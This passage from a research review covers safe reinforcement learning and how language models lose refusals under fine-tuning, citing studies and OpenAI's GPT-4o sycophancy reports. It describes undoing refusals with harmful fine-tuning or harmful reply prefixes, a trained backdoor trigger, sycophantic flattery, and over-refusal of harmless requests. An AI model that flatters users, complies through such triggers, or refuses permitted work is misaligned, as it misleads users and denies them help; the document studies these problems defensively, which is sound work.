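This guarantee requires a lot of data. On an 8 × 8 grid with four possible moves and δ at 0.05, trying the same move from the same square 100 times still leaves an uncertainty of 0.89. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 8,000 tries. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the full penalty may leave no permissible policy, so in practice they use a simpler measure of uncertainty and adjust κ after each episode by the same rule as for the Lagrange multiplier.

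So κ also falls during quiet periods. The consequences are milder, because even with κ at zero the planner must keep its predicted cost within budget, but it then has no margin for prediction errors. Since one κ applies everywhere, low costs on familiar routes also reduce the margin on routes the system has never tried.

Ma and colleagues tested CAP on 100 random grid worlds. It had no violations during training and earned rewards close to the best possible. Planning without the penalty caused the most violations, and planning with a fixed κ also did worse than CAP. In a simulated running task with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 episodes on average. A Lagrangian method needed 1,000 episodes to reach a similar reward and broke the limit in 108 of them.

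CAP did less well in a racing game where it worked from images and any skid counted as a violation. It skidded in about 93 of 200 episodes, compared with about 101 for the Lagrangian method, which also earned less reward than random driving. With image-based models, CAP estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks, and the proof doesn't show that this disagreement is large enough to cover their errors.

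### Why imperfect world models are exploitable

World models have since become more common, and the same concern has returned. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may not have time to stop.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some form of this problem is almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another under the model but a lower value in reality. In any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small variations on it, an imperfect model is exploitable unless all the policies have the same value under the model, all have the same value in reality, or their ranking is the same in both.

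The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy improve its value. If those directions differ anywhere between the model and reality, some small change improves the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality. If they match everywhere, the model and reality rank all policies identically. The theorem holds even when all the policies are nearly optimal, so excluding bad policies doesn't help. Because the reward can be any function of states and actions, the result also applies to cost, so an imperfect model can rank the more dangerous of two policies as safer.

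A finite list of policies can avoid the problem, but the paper finds no general condition that guarantees this. It does give a guarantee for a weaker standard, which ignores reversals unless both differences in value exceed a tolerance ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no larger reversal can occur when the planning horizon is at most:

> H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

Here δ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state. With ε at 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of 1 per cent is then safe for planning 11 steps ahead, which is about one second for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. Planning 100 steps ahead would require an error of about 1 in 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and many models will do better.

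### Small errors and rare errors

The same paper says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. Its theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that training will reach it or that the wrongly preferred policy will hurt anyone.

Some evidence suggests that stronger optimization doesn't always make exploitation worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample many plans at random. All of them overestimated their future reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The gradient-based planner overestimated the most at longer horizons. However, a version that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. The comparison measured errors in predicted reward,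 so differences in predicted danger could still be larger.

The objection is stronger for small errors than for rare ones. Suppose a person stands 2.1 metres from the warehouse robot, where the true speed limit is about 1.2 metres per second. If the learned limit is 1.25, the robot has about 6 centimetres less than the distance it needs, and the 20 centimetres already allowed for sensor error is more than that. The robot could make this error on every pass with little added risk.

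At 1.5 metres per second, it would be almost half a metre short. Like the error beside crouching workers, this one may barely show up in the test data yet occur every day in use. Engineers therefore need to know how often the check is wrong on average, how dangerous the worst permitted actions are, and whether those actions earn more reward.

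## What happens to safe behaviour when a controller's task or body changes?

A policy that stays within a limit can start to exceed it when its task changes, even if the limit stays the same. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned to slow down beside people, and its owners then retrain it to tow trolleys. The retraining changes the weights that made it slow down, so it may pass people too fast when it returns to its old task. A change to a robot's body, such as a broken leg on a walking robot, can have the same effect.

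Researchers call this problem safe continual reinforcement learning. Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, developed a learner that took on multiple tasks under safety constraints, including quadrotor control. Coursey and colleagues call it the first method of its kind, but note that its evaluation didn't measure forgetting. They define the problem as follows:

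> choose the policy that maximises reward on the current task, subject to
> expected total cost ≤ d on the current task and on every earlier task, and
> reward on every earlier task ≥ the best reward reached there − ε

The tolerance ε lets the policy lose a little reward on old tasks. There is no such tolerance for cost.

In these experiments, the programmers supply the cost signal, so the system doesn't have to learn what counts as dangerous. The policy's compliance with the limit erodes, while the definition of danger stays the same. That erosion still matters for any system whose trained policy is its only safeguard.

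### Damaged runners and a coffee mug

In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both had to run as far as possible under a fixed speed limit. Every million time steps, the researchers removed legs or put them back. They chose such drastic damage because a single policy could cope with milder changes, such as different mass or friction.

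The 2026 study used the same runners, with speed limits of about 3.2 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.6 for Ant. Each runner went through eight phases: intact, back damage, intact, front damage, back damage, intact, front damage and intact. The study added a robot arm that had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer, for two million steps each, and then repeat all three. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 for a mug lying on its side.

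The runners are a weak test of whether a policy retains safe behaviour, because a robot that can no longer run can't break a speed limit. When HalfCheetah trained on reward alone, its total cost per visit averaged about 20,000 with both legs, 1,200 without the back leg and 900 without the front leg. The mug is a better test because a clumsy arm can easily knock it over.

One of the algorithms was constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method in safe reinforcement learning. It updates the policy in small steps, each chosen to maximize reward while keeping estimated cost within the budget. CPO's safety violations spiked when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug had never changed. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot its safety constraint when the reward changed.

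The spike on the first visit could also have occurred because the arm had never learned to avoid the mug along the route to the button. The spike on the return visit is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised that task for two million steps. But CPO seems to have recovered quickly, since its total cost on the button task averaged 8,388, while Safe EWC, which showed no such spike, averaged 42,172. On the tap and the drawer, CPO's cost was about six times that of Safe EWC. All these figures varied widely between runs.

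### What elastic weight consolidation protects

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a common remedy for forgetting. After each task, the system saves the network's weights θ* and calculates how important each weight was. Training on the next task then minimises:

> L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_new is the ordinary training loss on the new task, and λ, which is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier, sets the strength of the penalty. To find the importance Fᵢ, the system samples situations and actions from the old task. It measures how strongly a small change in weight i would alter the log-probability of each action, then squares these values and averages them. The penalty therefore resists changes more strongly for weights that mattered to the old behaviour than for the rest.

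This formula has no cost term. Fᵢ measures how much a weight affected the old policy's choices, safe or unsafe, so EWC preserves speeding as readily as obeying a speed limit. In the 2025 study, PPO with EWC forgot less than CPO on the intact HalfCheetah. Its reward fell by 26 per cent between visits, against 47 per cent for CPO, but its total cost was 25,044, against 787. The PPO policy had trained on reward alone and had never learned to obey the speed limit, however, so EWC had no safe behaviour to preserve.

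*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy in simulation to move a robot arm to four targets while keeping its joints within safe angles, then continued training on the real arm, one target at a time. When this further training used only elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and the reward, the reward improved slightly, but the arm sped up, overshot its targets and ran into its joint limits, and it did not recover during the experiment.

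Their own method kept cost in the training objective alongside EWC. Cost stayed low on average, and the policy forgot less than one trained for safety without EWC, but it adapted more slowly. In a harder grasping task, the method raised the success rate on the real arm from 20 to 60 per cent over five runs.

EWC can fail to preserve even a safe policy because its penalty discourages weight changes but doesn't prevent them. Suppose λF is 1 for some weight, and the new reward pushes that weight with a constant force g. The loss is then −gx + x²/2, where x is the distance from the old value, and training settles at x = g. If the robot's choice becomes unsafe beyond x = 1.5, it stays safe under a force of 1 but not under a force of 2. A larger λ would keep the weight closer to its old value, but in the 2025 study, which tried values from 0.5 to 100, raising λ didn't always improve memory.

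The sample used to calculate F may be another weakness, because a careful policy rarely gets into dangerous situations and the sample therefore contains few of them. Weights that matter only in those situations would be assigned low importance and remain free to change. This would be another form of the avoidance loop, though none of these experiments tests it directly.

### Adding cost to EWC

Coursey and colleagues tried two ways to make EWC account for safety. *Safe EWC* subtracts five times the cost from the reward, so the policy learns to avoid cost and EWC then protects what it has learned. *Cost-Fisher EWC* keeps the reward unchanged and multiplies each sampled situation's contribution to the importance calculation by 1/(c + 1), where c is the situation's cost. This should protect the weights that produce safe behaviour while letting those that produce unsafe behaviour change.

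The table shows the 2026 results for HalfCheetah and the arm, averaged over five runs and all tasks. Forgetting is the drop in performance between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of the improvement made on that task. Performance means reward for HalfCheetah and success rate for the arm.

| Method | Runner: total cost | Runner: forgetting | Arm: total cost | Arm: forgetting | Arm: success |
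|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 7,368 | 0.242 | 112,210 | 0.440 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.588 | 68,818 | 0.560 | 85% |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 831 | 0.284 | 55,758 | 0.025 | 12% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 577 | 0.242 | 18,057 | −0.618 | 1% |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.242 | 130,253 | 0.366 | 88% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.180 | 25,014 | 0.070 | 14% |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 6,294 | 0.221 | 126,259 | 0.510 | 79% |

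Cost-Fisher EWC hardly reduced cost. The runner's cost at each step is either 0 or 1, so a step above the speed limit still counted half as much as a safe one. Loosening a weight also doesn't push it towards safer behaviour, and the reward still favoured speed.

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on the runner, but on the arm its success rate was 14 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for ordinary EWC. The researchers also tried adding the cost penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. They suggest that this penalty was too weak, because costs were much higher. But every figure they report for this version is identical to that for ordinary EWC. The penalty probably had no effect, because a recorded cost doesn't depend on the weights and so its gradient is zero.

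Coursey and colleagues conclude that current methods don't solve safe continual reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence comes from the arm, where methods that completed the tasks often tipped the mug, and those that tipped it less mostly failed. The failing methods' low forgetting scores mean little, because an arm that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has almost nothing to forget. The conflict was milder on Ant, where PPO with a PID multiplier scored only 0.013 for forgetting and had a total cost of 801, compared with 9,181 for PPO alone.

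These scores measure how well a policy retains task performance, not safety. The study also didn't test PPO with Safe EWC's fixed cost penalty but without EWC, so EWC's own contribution is unknown. The fixed penalty may also have helped. A runner without its front leg seldom breaks the speed limit, so a Lagrange multiplier can fall during that phase and leave only a small penalty for speeding when the leg returns. On the intact HalfCheetah, the total cost was 433 for Safe EWC and 1,611 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

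Other learning algorithms may forget more slowly than PPO. In the parking experiment by Nolle and colleagues, PPO lost its old skill soon after the task changed, whereas a large replay buffer delayed this loss in another algorithm.

### SafeAdapt's certified box

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, replaces EWC's soft penalty with a hard boundary. It has three steps:

1. *List the safe actions.* A critical state is one in which at least one action is unsafe. For each critical state, the method uses labels from engineers to list the safe actions.
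2. *Compute a box of weights.* Starting from a safe policy with weights θ*, it finds a range θ*ᵢ ± αᵢ for each weight. Every policy whose weights all lie within these ranges must choose a safe action in every critical state.
3. *Clip each update.* The policy then trains on the new task with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. If an update moves a weight outside its range, the method resets it to the nearest edge.

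The box contains infinitely many policies, so the method can't test them one by one. Instead it passes whole ranges through the network, a technique called interval bound propagation. For example, if a weight between 0.8 and 1.2 multiplies an input of 2, the result lies between 1.6 and 2.4. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every action's score, and from these the method calculates the lowest total probability that the safe actions could have. In every critical state, that probability must exceed:

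> M / (1 + M)

M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. If M is 3, the threshold is three quarters. When three safe actions share more than three quarters of the probability, at least one of them has more than a quarter, and the unsafe actions together have less than a quarter, so the most probable action must be safe. The method makes the box as large as possible while this condition holds.

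Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses ice without falling into holes, and in Poisoned Apple it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. Each policy was safe in every critical state of one layout before it was trained on another. The results are averages over ten runs.

| World | Method | Critical states still safe, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Reward, new layout |
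|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | No protection | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | No protection | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | No protection | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

Since every policy was safe at the start, the losses of safety under EWC are clear cases of forgetting. On the small lake, EWC left 6 per cent of critical states unsafe, but 40 per cent of episodes went wrong because the agent's route passed through those states. In Poisoned Apple, 7 per cent of critical states became unsafe but no episode reached them, so counting accidents would not have revealed the change.

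SafeAdapt preserved safety but did not always preserve task performance. In the old Poisoned Apple layout, its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with no protection. On the larger lake, it failed to learn the new layout in about one in eight runs.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate depends on a complete list of unsafe actions. If the list omits a hole, every policy in the box could lead into it. The labels also cover only one step, so they would miss dangers that take several steps to unfold. Anisimov and colleagues suggest that a more elaborate safety check could supply labels that cover more steps.

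The guarantee covers only the old task. An agent can fall into any number of holes while learning the new layout and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as it would cross the old layout safely. A warehouse robot with such a guarantee could still hit people while learning to tow trolleys.

The agent must also always take its most probable action. PPO normally samples actions at random during training. If three of four actions are safe, a certified policy may still give the unsafe one a probability of almost a quarter. Over ten such choices, sampling could lead to at least one unsafe action about 94 per cent of the time.

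The experiments used grids of at most 64 squares and only one change of task, whereas a robot with a camera has far too many possible states to list. Interval bounds also get looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box that the method can certify. To stay safe on several old tasks at once, a policy would have to remain inside all their boxes, which would probably leave less room to learn with each new task.

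### Shields can hide forgetting

A shield checks each action as the system runs and replaces the unsafe ones, as the Blocker did in Pong. Unlike SafeAdapt, it can protect people during a new task, provided its definition of danger still applies. But Anisimov and colleagues warn that shields may hide forgetting, because the policy can stop choosing safe actions without causing any accidents.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in a game of competing snakes, agents trained with a shield caused more safety violations once it was off than agents trained without one. This was true even when the shielded agents lost 100 points for every blocked action. All the agents performed similarly with the shield on, so testing them only that way would not have revealed the difference.

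The snake agents had never learned to avoid the danger well, so they didn't forget how, but a shield could hide forgetting in the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that agents relied too heavily on a shield that the researchers switched off suddenly. It proposes phasing the shield out by applying it less and less often, so that the agent experiences the penalties for its own mistakes. That suits training in simulation, or dangers with minor consequences. For a robot working among people, engineers could keep the shield on the robot and test the policy without it in a simulator.

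Counting how often the shield intervenes is another way to notice forgetting, but the count can also rise because the shield has improved, not because the policy has got worse. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) examined a simulated vehicle whose mass and braking force changed. With an outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavy or its brakes were weak. Correcting the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions, but with weak brakes the shield then intervened more often, because it correctly allowed for a longer stopping distance.

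A shield that repeatedly overrides its policy can also stop the machine from completing its task. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls this "shield collapse". In one example, a robot kept reaching for an onion while the shield kept steering its gripper away from nearby bottles. The paper proposes training the policy on the shield's corrections so that fewer are needed.

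### When the old limit no longer fits

If the warehouse robot's tyres wear down, SafeAdapt would preserve speeds that are no longer safe. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of how robots improve themselves, recommends reassessing old safety labels against the robot's current dynamics and sensors.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compared fixed and adjustable limits for a simulated car merging onto a motorway. Traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed during the test. The adjustable version used current and predicted conditions to set limits such as the minimum gap to the car in front. It averaged 1.55 violations, against 4.76 with fixed limits and 165 with no limits, but its reward was about 8 per cent lower than with fixed limits.

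The adjustable limits also left slightly less clearance on average than the fixed ones but led to fewer violations. This suggests that they required space where it mattered most instead of everywhere. However, the system read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them, and if it misclassified dense traffic as light, it could relax its limits when they needed to be tighter.

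## Do language models lose safety behaviour as they are retrained?

A language model can lose some of its refusals when it is retrained, much as a robot arm can stop avoiding a mug when its reward changes. Developers first train the model to decline harmful requests. They or their customers then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular job, such as writing code or answering medical questions. The new examples are usually harmless, so they give the model no practice at refusing.

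Researchers usually measure this erosion by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the share it answers.

### Refusals in the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To teach refusals, developers first train the model to imitate written examples in which a refusal follows a harmful request. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the better of the model's own replies. Both steps adjust the same weights that produce every other answer. Fine-tuning adjusts them again to minimise, over the new examples:

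> loss = −Σ log p(next token, given the request and the reply so far)

If every training example shows a request followed directly by an answer, the model becomes more likely to start answering at once. The same weights handle harmful requests, so this tendency can spread to them.

In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested models on 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, the share of seriously harmful replies rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They suggested catastrophic forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless as possible causes.

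A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposed that refusals are so fragile because safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version without safety training gave harmful replies 68.6 per cent of the time, but only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the replies of safety-trained models with harmful text, the models continued with harmful content more than half the time.

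Both training steps encourage this shortcut. People rarely write training examples in which a reply starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the avoidance loop recurs within a single reply, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation, and training therefore never penalises that continuation.

Safety behaviour that depends on the first few tokens of a reply is easy to undo. Six training updates on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the first tokens changed most. However, Qi and colleagues extended safety behaviour to later tokens by training on examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as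 strongly as a standard method.

### A danger estimate that survives

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They might not be able to if forgetting were the whole explanation for their loss of safety behaviour. The study covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). All five training datasets were harmless.

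In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general and coding instructions caused most of these rises. Training on school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although mathematics raised the share by 23 to 35 points in one model. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 points.

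For each original model, the researchers fitted a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, it missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

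In the terms used for the warehouse robot, the danger estimate seems to remain intact while something closer to the threshold changes. However, a classifier can only show that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation at the end of the request also fell, to a median of 84 per cent of its original size in the weakened versions. Still, if the distinction is mostly intact, restoring refusals may take only a few examples.

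### Three tasks in six orders

Most of these experiments involve a single round of fine-tuning, whereas a model in use may go through several. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, in every possible order, using 5,000 harmless examples for each task. They tested the models on 240 harmful requests after each task. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B answered 52.1 per cent of the harmful requests and Llama-3-8B answered 5.8 per cent.

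| Order of tasks | Mistral: harmful requests answered after tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Llama: harmful requests answered after tasks 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2%, 72.5%, 76.2% | 30.4%, 30.4%, 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4%, 72.9%, 57.9% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3%, 66.2%, 74.6% | 28.7%, 30.4%, 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2%, 75.0%, 73.8% | 30.4%, 34.6%, 33.8% |
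| Summaries, science, code | 68.3%, 75.8%, 67.1% | 28.7%, 38.8%, 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4%, 62.5%, 62.5% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 27.9% |

Every task order left both models less safe than they started, but safety didn't fall at every step. After the first task, the share of harmful requests they answered rose in 14 of the 24 remaining steps, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 2. Llama answered 19.6 per cent of harmful requests after training on the 15,000 examples in one order, and 52.1 per cent after training on the same examples in another. Both models did worst when science questions came last, while ending with code lowered the rate in all four cases.

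On average, the first task raised the rate the most. Llama's mean rate went from 5.8 to 23.2, 29.7 and 33.5 per cent. Mistral's went from 52.1 to 64.3 and 70.8, then fell slightly to 68.7. Both rates seem to be levelling off, but three tasks are too few to show that this would continue. The tasks don't have to be varied for safety to decline, since three successive batches of code raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

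### Which examples do the damage

If some training examples weaken refusals more than others, a developer could leave out the ones that weaken them most. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked examples by the size of their gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the model's weights. They then fine-tuned models on different fifths of Dolly, another public set of instructions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 2.1 per cent to 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent after training on a random selection, and 5.8 per cent after training on examples with gradients near the median.

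The examples with the largest gradients were ordinary in subject, but they mostly had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. A chat model that usually writes at length would rarely produce such answers. Nearly all the training on a short answer falls on the first few tokens, where refusals are most fragile, which may be why these examples do so much damage.

The resulting method keeps only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. Bach and colleagues tested it on three models that learned four tasks in sequence. The figures below are averages over all four stages, so they don't show whether the loss of safety levelled off.

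| Harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Fifth nearest the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting examples worked much better than capping the size of each update, which left Qwen2.5 at 31.2 per cent. Task performance matched ordinary fine-tuning on Llama and exceeded it on the other two models. The method needs no safety examples, but it adds 51 per cent to the training computation because it calculates gradients for examples it then discards. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead protected refusals even better, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

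### Replaying refusals

Another approach is to mix old safety examples into the new training data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies was 21.8 per cent with 250 refusals added to the Alpaca data, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. Adding 1,000 refusals did not lower the rate further.

Later methods also store how the original model responded. Dark experience replay (DER) keeps the score that the safe model gave to every possible next token in each stored example, and penalises the new model for departing from those scores:

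> loss = loss on the new task + λ × average squared difference from the stored scores

In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues compared DER with five other continual-learning methods. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it on one further task. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 66.0 per cent of harmful requests when the task was mathematics, 46.4 per cent when it was code and 6.2 per cent when it was rating film reviews. With DER, it answered between 0.5 and 0.7 per cent for all three tasks, and task scores fell by at most 2.8 points. With another replay method, it answered even fewer, but its score on film reviews fell by 8 points.

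DER also did well when part of a customer's data was harmful. With 30 per cent harmful examples in the mathematics data, the model answered 4.8 per cent of harmful requests. Another method stored no safety examples and only kept the model's internal activity close to its old values. With that method, the rate jumped from 2.7 to 55.6 per cent when the harmful share of the data rose from 10 to 20 per cent. DER also reduced harmful replies from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent on Gemma-2B.

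Alssum and colleagues found a large loss of safety behaviour after retraining on mathematics, whereas Cao and colleagues found that it had little effect on most of the models they studied. The two groups used different models and amounts of training, and Alssum and colleagues had added their own safety training to a base model. Refusals may be harder to remove when a developer has trained them in more thoroughly.

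Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay over a sequence of tasks by mixing 500 stored examples into each task's 5,000 examples. Of the stored examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request, taken from a test set written to look harmful, with a helpful answer. They compared training on the stored answers, training to match the original model's scores (DER), and doing both. The table gives averages over three of the six task orders.

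| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| New tasks and stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| New tasks and DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| New tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

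DER mostly preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Training on stored answers made Mistral far stricter than it had been originally, so it added a new limit rather than preserving an old one. When the store held equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests was 11 to 15 percentage points lower, but it answered harmful requests at a rate 1 to 6 points higher.

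### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that an April 2025 update made the model behind ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's written guidance for its models already discouraged flattery, so the update loosened a behavioural limit even though the written standard hadn't changed. The loosened limit concerned flattery, which isn't catastrophic, rather than the refusal of dangerous requests.

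OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made one of its models more flattering. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

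This can happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose a candid reply scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points lower on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings 0.3, the candid reply wins by 1.4 to 0.9, but with equal weights the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.0.

The update did well in OpenAI's pre-launch tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to get. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the test and trial results were positive.

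The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good.

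OpenAI's own early assessment is that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. The case is still good evidence that a limit can weaken when developers add a new objective, even if the old signal remains in training.

### What a refusal rate misses

Testing only refusals would probably not have caught the GPT-4o problem, because a model can flatter its users and still decline every harmful request. Refusal rates also don't reflect several changes in the refusals themselves.

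The most obvious omission is excessive refusal, since a model that declines every request gets a perfect safety score. A drop in refusals can be an improvement. When Llama was trained only on new tasks, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 72.4 to 11.1 per cent, which was an improvement, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 5.8 to 38.3 per cent. Researchers need both rates to distinguish better judgement of danger from a general shift towards answering. Task scores don't help, because they were similar whichever form of replay Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used.

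Harmful replies can also become rarer because a model is less capable. Qi and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning didn't always increase harmful replies, and suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering. For this reason, Cao and colleagues counted incoherent answers separately from refusals. Lost capability might also explain some of the drops in harmful replies after code training, though the published rates can't show whether it does.

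An average can hide larger declines in particular categories. In the 2023 tests, refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others. A fixed list of test requests can also miss a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when they ended with three particular nonsense words. Its rate of harmful replies was 4.2 per cent on the ordinary test and 63.3 per cent with the words added.

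Internal measurements can add information, but they don't replace behavioural tests. Cao and colleagues' classifier ranked the fine-tuned versions of one model well, but its readings weren't comparable across models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in the models' internal activity that is associated with refusal. DER preserved this direction better than training on stored answers did, but the models trained on stored answers complied with fewer harmful requests.

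### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Larger models can be affected too, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a commercial product, lost refusals in 2023. The best recent comparison of sizes comes from Cao and colleagues, who applied the same training to models in the Qwen3 family. Among versions with weakened refusals, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 23 to 34 per cent of harmful requests, the 14-billion model 13 to 36 per cent, and the 32-billion model 13 to 22 per cent. The largest was somewhat more resistant, but all nine of its versions trained on general or coding instructions still crossed the 10-point mark.

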